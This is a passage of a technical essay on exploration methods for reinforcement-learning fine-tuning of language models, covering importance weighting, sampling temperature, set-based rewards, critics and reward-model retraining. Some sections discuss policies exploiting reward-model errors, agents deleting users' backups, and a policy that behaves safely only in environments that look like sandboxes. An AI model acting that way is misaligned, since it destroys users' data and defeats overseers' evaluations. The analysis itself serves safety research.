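| Limit on large weights only, as in MiniMax's CISPO | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Limits on both large and small weights | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| PPO | 0 | 0.00001 |

PPO ignores the bad response because the response's probability has already fallen past PPO's cutoff. Setting a minimum as well as a maximum on importance weights trains the policy on the response almost as if it were common, though developers do this for stability.

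Programs usually apply the weights token by token, which weakens the correction. If a 100-token response is 100,000 times less likely under the policy than under the source and every token contributes equally, each token's ratio is 0.89, so each token's update keeps 89% of its unweighted size. *Off-Policy RL* calls the weight for the whole response the principled choice but notes that it is much noisier. It also points out that clipping makes the update sensitive to a constant added to every score, which makes no difference in on-policy training. With clipping, a positive constant pushes the policy toward imitating the source.

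In Osband's digit experiment with the 1,000-update delay, exact weights cut the error rate from 90% to about 8%. Osband's own method reached 2% without the source's probabilities. It multiplies each update by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the advantage times −log p. The gate leaves updates from surprising successes almost unchanged and shrinks those from surprising failures to almost nothing.

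Osband argues that exact importance weights can't match the gate even on average, because they treat successes and failures alike. The proposition behind this assumes that the weights on wrong answers stay well above zero. But exact weights shrink as the policy's probability of those answers falls, and on average they give the true gradient. The 8% error more likely comes from noise.

The gate suits digit recognition, where a mistake that the network has nearly stopped making deserves little attention. It is unsuitable for severe actions because the correction gets weaker as the action gets worse. A destructive response with a probability of one in a million gets a gate of about one in a million if its advantage is −1, and about one in a trillion if its advantage is −2.

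### Changing how the policy samples

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to widen sampling. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, which flattens the probabilities. With logits of 2, 1, 0 and −10, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the last token's probability from about 0.0004% to about 0.13%.

Raising the sampling temperature makes nonsense more likely, along with other unlikely behavior. Suppose that at every position three sensible tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and 100,000 nonsense tokens each have a logit of −15. At a temperature of 1, a 100-token answer has a 76% chance of containing no nonsense tokens. At a temperature of 1.2, the chance is 1.4%.

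Developers can also start the policy partway through a response. Yang and colleagues describe a method that starts near the end of a demonstration and moves the starting point back as the policy improves. They also describe methods that branch at positions where the policy is uncertain. An agent that rarely opens the alarming log file could start every run with the file already open. But the developers have to know which file matters, and the agent gets no practice deciding to open it.

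Exploration bonuses add reward for novelty. Some treat improbable tokens as novel, and Yang and colleagues warn that a policy can then earn the bonus with incoherent text. Others measure the novelty of a whole response. In *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimate the direction in which each response in a group would move the model's weights, using the network's last layer to save compute. They give extra reward to correct responses whose direction differs from the others. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, their 4-billion-weight model solved 20.1% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 10.0% after plain GRPO and 16.1% with an entropy bonus. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so the gap over the entropy bonus is about one problem.

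#### Scoring sets of responses

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards sets of responses. A set's score is its average reward times its diversity, which is the number of distinct strategies in the set divided by the number of responses. A language model sorts the responses by strategy. Each response's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

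Suppose seven of eight responses are correct and use the same method, and the eighth is wrong but tries a new one. A set of four without the wrong answer scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, and a set with it scores 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375. The wrong answer's zero from the reward model lowers the set's score, but its new method raises the score more. The wrong answer therefore gets an advantage of about +0.06, and each correct answer gets about −0.01. Under GRPO without rescaling, the wrong answer would get −0.875.

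Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with eight responses per prompt. On held-out problems, their set-based method raised the share solved in at least one of k attempts by up to 20%. Models trained with GRPO, with or without a diversity bonus on each response, had fallen behind the base model when k reached 32. During training, the number of distinct strategies among correct answers rose steadily with the set-based method, stayed flat with the diversity bonus, and began to fall after about 200 steps with GRPO alone.

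The two methods treat a wrong answer that looks nothing like the right ones in opposite ways. Liang and colleagues penalize it more heavily than a near miss because they think it is probably nonsense, while Orney and colleagues may reward it as a promising attempt. Both methods beat plain GRPO on mathematics, so those results don't settle which treatment is better. For an agent with access to someone's files, rewarding a failed attempt for its novelty could reinforce a new way of destroying them. Both methods also work only with the responses in the group, so neither can reinforce a strategy that none of the eight responses uses.

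#### Exploring with the base model

Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm collects scores for a varied selection of the base model's responses and fits a reward estimate to those scores. It then samples new responses with probabilities proportional to p₀(y) × exp(estimated reward/β), ignoring the estimate wherever the collected scores give no basis for it. It does this by drawing from the base model and rejecting most of the draws. It gets scores for the accepted responses, refits the estimate and repeats.

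The estimate lets a modest number of scores affect every response the algorithm considers, including those nobody has scored. This depends on rewards being a linear function of known features. Poor coverage also still requires many base-model draws, because the number of draws grows with C.

XPO adds an exploration bonus to the training objective. The number of scores it needs doesn't depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to optimize its objective efficiently, even for linear softmax policies. More generally, Foster and colleagues prove that no method that explores only with linear softmax policies and outputs one can both use few scores and run in a reasonable time. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by using rejection sampling from the base model.

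They also show that exploring token by token can help greatly. Suppose each of 20 tokens in a good response has a 10% chance under the base model and is nearly certain under the optimal policy. The optimal policy is then about 10^20 times as likely as the base model to produce the whole response, but only about 10 times as likely to produce any one token. Their token-level algorithm depends on the smaller ratio, but it needs further assumptions about the form of the optimal policy and must be able to restart from any partial response.

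#### Choosing which responses to label

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the largest savings in feedback. They trained a 9-billion-weight Gemma model, continually updating both the policy and the reward model. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The reward model had 100 variants of its final layers, and the program selected for comparison the two responses for which the variants' predictions of people's preference differed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the model matched one trained conventionally on 200,000.

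Asghari and colleagues projected their 1,000-fold saving by fitting a curve to their results and extending it to a million comparisons. Their experiments used a larger reward model, trained on human feedback, in place of people for both training and testing.

The method reduces the number of labels needed, but it doesn't make rare responses more likely to appear, because all 16 candidates come from the current policy. The program also samples only from the five most likely tokens at each position, so a response that needs any other token cannot appear, even if the policy gives it some probability. If the reward model were accurate, there would be no disagreement to resolve, and picking informative pairs would not help.

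### A value for every next token

An all-action gradient uses one update to adjust the probability of every token the policy could write at a position, including those it did not write. This requires Q(s, a) for each token. Q(s, a) is the average score the policy would get if it were forced to write token a after the text s and then continued as usual. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) uses this definition for language models. Nobody can score all the possible responses to a prompt, but the policy chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens at any one position, which is few enough to sum over.

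Trying out every token would take far too much compute. A 500-token response would need 50 million continuations, even with only one for each candidate token at each position. The program instead trains a second network, the critic, to predict Q. *Mean Actor Critic* (2017) describes an agent that learns this way. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (2016) applies a similar method to text, with a critic that sees the reference answer and estimates a value for every possible next word.

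A critic can estimate values for tokens the policy did not write, at positions it did reach. The standard update still multiplies each token's advantage by its probability, so its average is the same as when only sampled tokens are used, but with less noise. The natural policy gradient removes this probability factor but requires an advantage for every option. A critic can provide one for every token, but no network could list one for each of 10^500 responses.

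Even an exact Q can be low for a token that has a high-scoring continuation, because Q averages over the policy's own continuations. In the "wedding" and "party" example, if the policy adds the high-scoring "at Chuck-E-Cheese" once in every 1,000 times it samples "party", then Q is only 0.5015 for "party" and 1 for "wedding". The update still favors "wedding", whether or not it includes the probability.

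The critic is the weak point in practice. Its predictions for tokens the policy never writes are extrapolations, since no continuation from them has received a score. *Mean Actor Critic* acknowledges that a poor value estimate can make the all-action method worse than the ordinary one. *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that averaging over more actions removes most of the variance, but this doesn't correct the critic's errors. For language models, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) leaves critics out, calling it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to get reliable ones in a general and scalable way. *Le Critique* (2026) uses a critic only to supply the baseline for advantages, where its errors add noise without changing the average update.

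### Gradients through the reward model

The standard algorithms don't use a learned reward model's gradient, which shows how the score would change if the response changed slightly. Image generators can be trained on it directly, because an image is a grid of continuous values that the generator computes from random noise and its weights by smooth operations. The chain rule can therefore carry the gradient back through the image to the weights. For a color image of 512 by 512 pixels, the gradient at the image has 786,432 components, one for each color value, while the score is a single number.

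These slopes describe the reward only near the image. Suppose a generator draws a single number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward has a small peak at 0 and a much taller one at 10, with a valley at 5. The slope points toward the small peak unless the draw is above 5, which happens about once in 3.5 million tries. If the reward is smooth, the slopes give, on average, the same gradient of average reward as scores alone would, so the tall peak still counts in proportion to how often the generator gets near it.

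Text is harder, because no token lies halfway between "party" and "wedding". A program can compute the slope of the reward model's score with respect to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. But moving along that slope leads to numbers that match no token, an input the reward model has never scored. Replacing one word with another is a large jump, so the slope at the first word may not predict the second word's score well.

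*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) defines the corresponding quantity for language models, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the state. The slope can indicate which way a state should change as well as how good it is, but only for small changes. It may not lead from a rude answer to a polite one, because the two may be several words apart, with worse answers in between.

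### Wider sampling exposes the reward model's errors

With a real reward model, any method that trains on rare responses also trains on their scores, including the wrong ones. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives 5 points to a kind of gibberish that the policy writes one time in a million, and the policy's average is 0.7. On-policy, the push toward the gibberish is about four millionths, and the error is benign in Shang and colleagues' sense. If a wider sampler makes the gibberish 10% of the samples and the program doesn't reweight them, the push is 0.43, twice the first push toward the good response in the three-response example.

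Ordinary training has a milder form of this problem. Ackermann and colleagues note that the labeled pairs usually come from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from that model. The reward score keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or drops. They show that even unlimited labels and training may not produce the best policy, because a reward model that can't match human judgment everywhere will match it best on the original model's responses.

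Their remedy is to use importance sampling when training the reward model. Each labeled pair gets a weight equal to how much more likely its two responses are under the current policy than under the original one. The method retrains the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 training samples and needs no new labels. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, a larger reward model used as the judge preferred the trained model's summaries to reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard PPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 89.6% and 80.5%.

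The reweighting may explain only part of the improvement, because the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy at each stage. In a separate comparison with one run per method, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only the new reference point won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to control noise, so a pair with an original weight of a million would count only about 1.4% more than a pair with a weight of 1.

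Stronger weights would need far more data. In their error bound, the reward model's excess error grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so a largest weight 1,000 times larger needs a million times as many pairs to keep the same bound. Reweighting also only changes how much each labeled pair counts in training. If no pair shows an agent deleting a user's backups, no set of weights will make the reward model reliable on that action, and someone has to label new responses. The method of Asghari and colleagues could help choose which responses to label, once something other than the current policy has written them.

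### Severe actions in simulation

Preference pairs can cover destructive actions using only text, while a wider sampler needs a safe environment to act in. A developer can write commands that would delete the backups and pair them with a response that asks first, without anyone running either. This is harder when the agent works in many steps, because what it does next depends on what the computer returns, and someone has to simulate that output.

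A sandbox can supply those replies, but their accuracy depends on how well its builders understood the real system. If the sandbox looks different from a customer's machine, the policy may learn to leave backups alone only in places that look like a sandbox. The reward model's input must also show the damage. If the simulated backup server reports success whatever happens, even an accurate reward model will score the wrong outcome.

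Training heavily on planted mistakes can also weaken good behavior that resembles them. In the earlier disk-cleaning example, the good response deletes temporary files, the destructive response deletes the backups, and the similarity between them is 0.8. Suppose 10% of the samples are planted copies of the destructive response. The push on that response is 0.1 × −1.7 = −0.17, which adds a push of 0.8 × −0.17 = −0.136 to the good response. This cancels roughly 70% of the good response's own push from the other 90% of samples, which is about +0.19. Developers would have to add tasks in which deleting files is plainly right, or the policy may stop clearing the disk.
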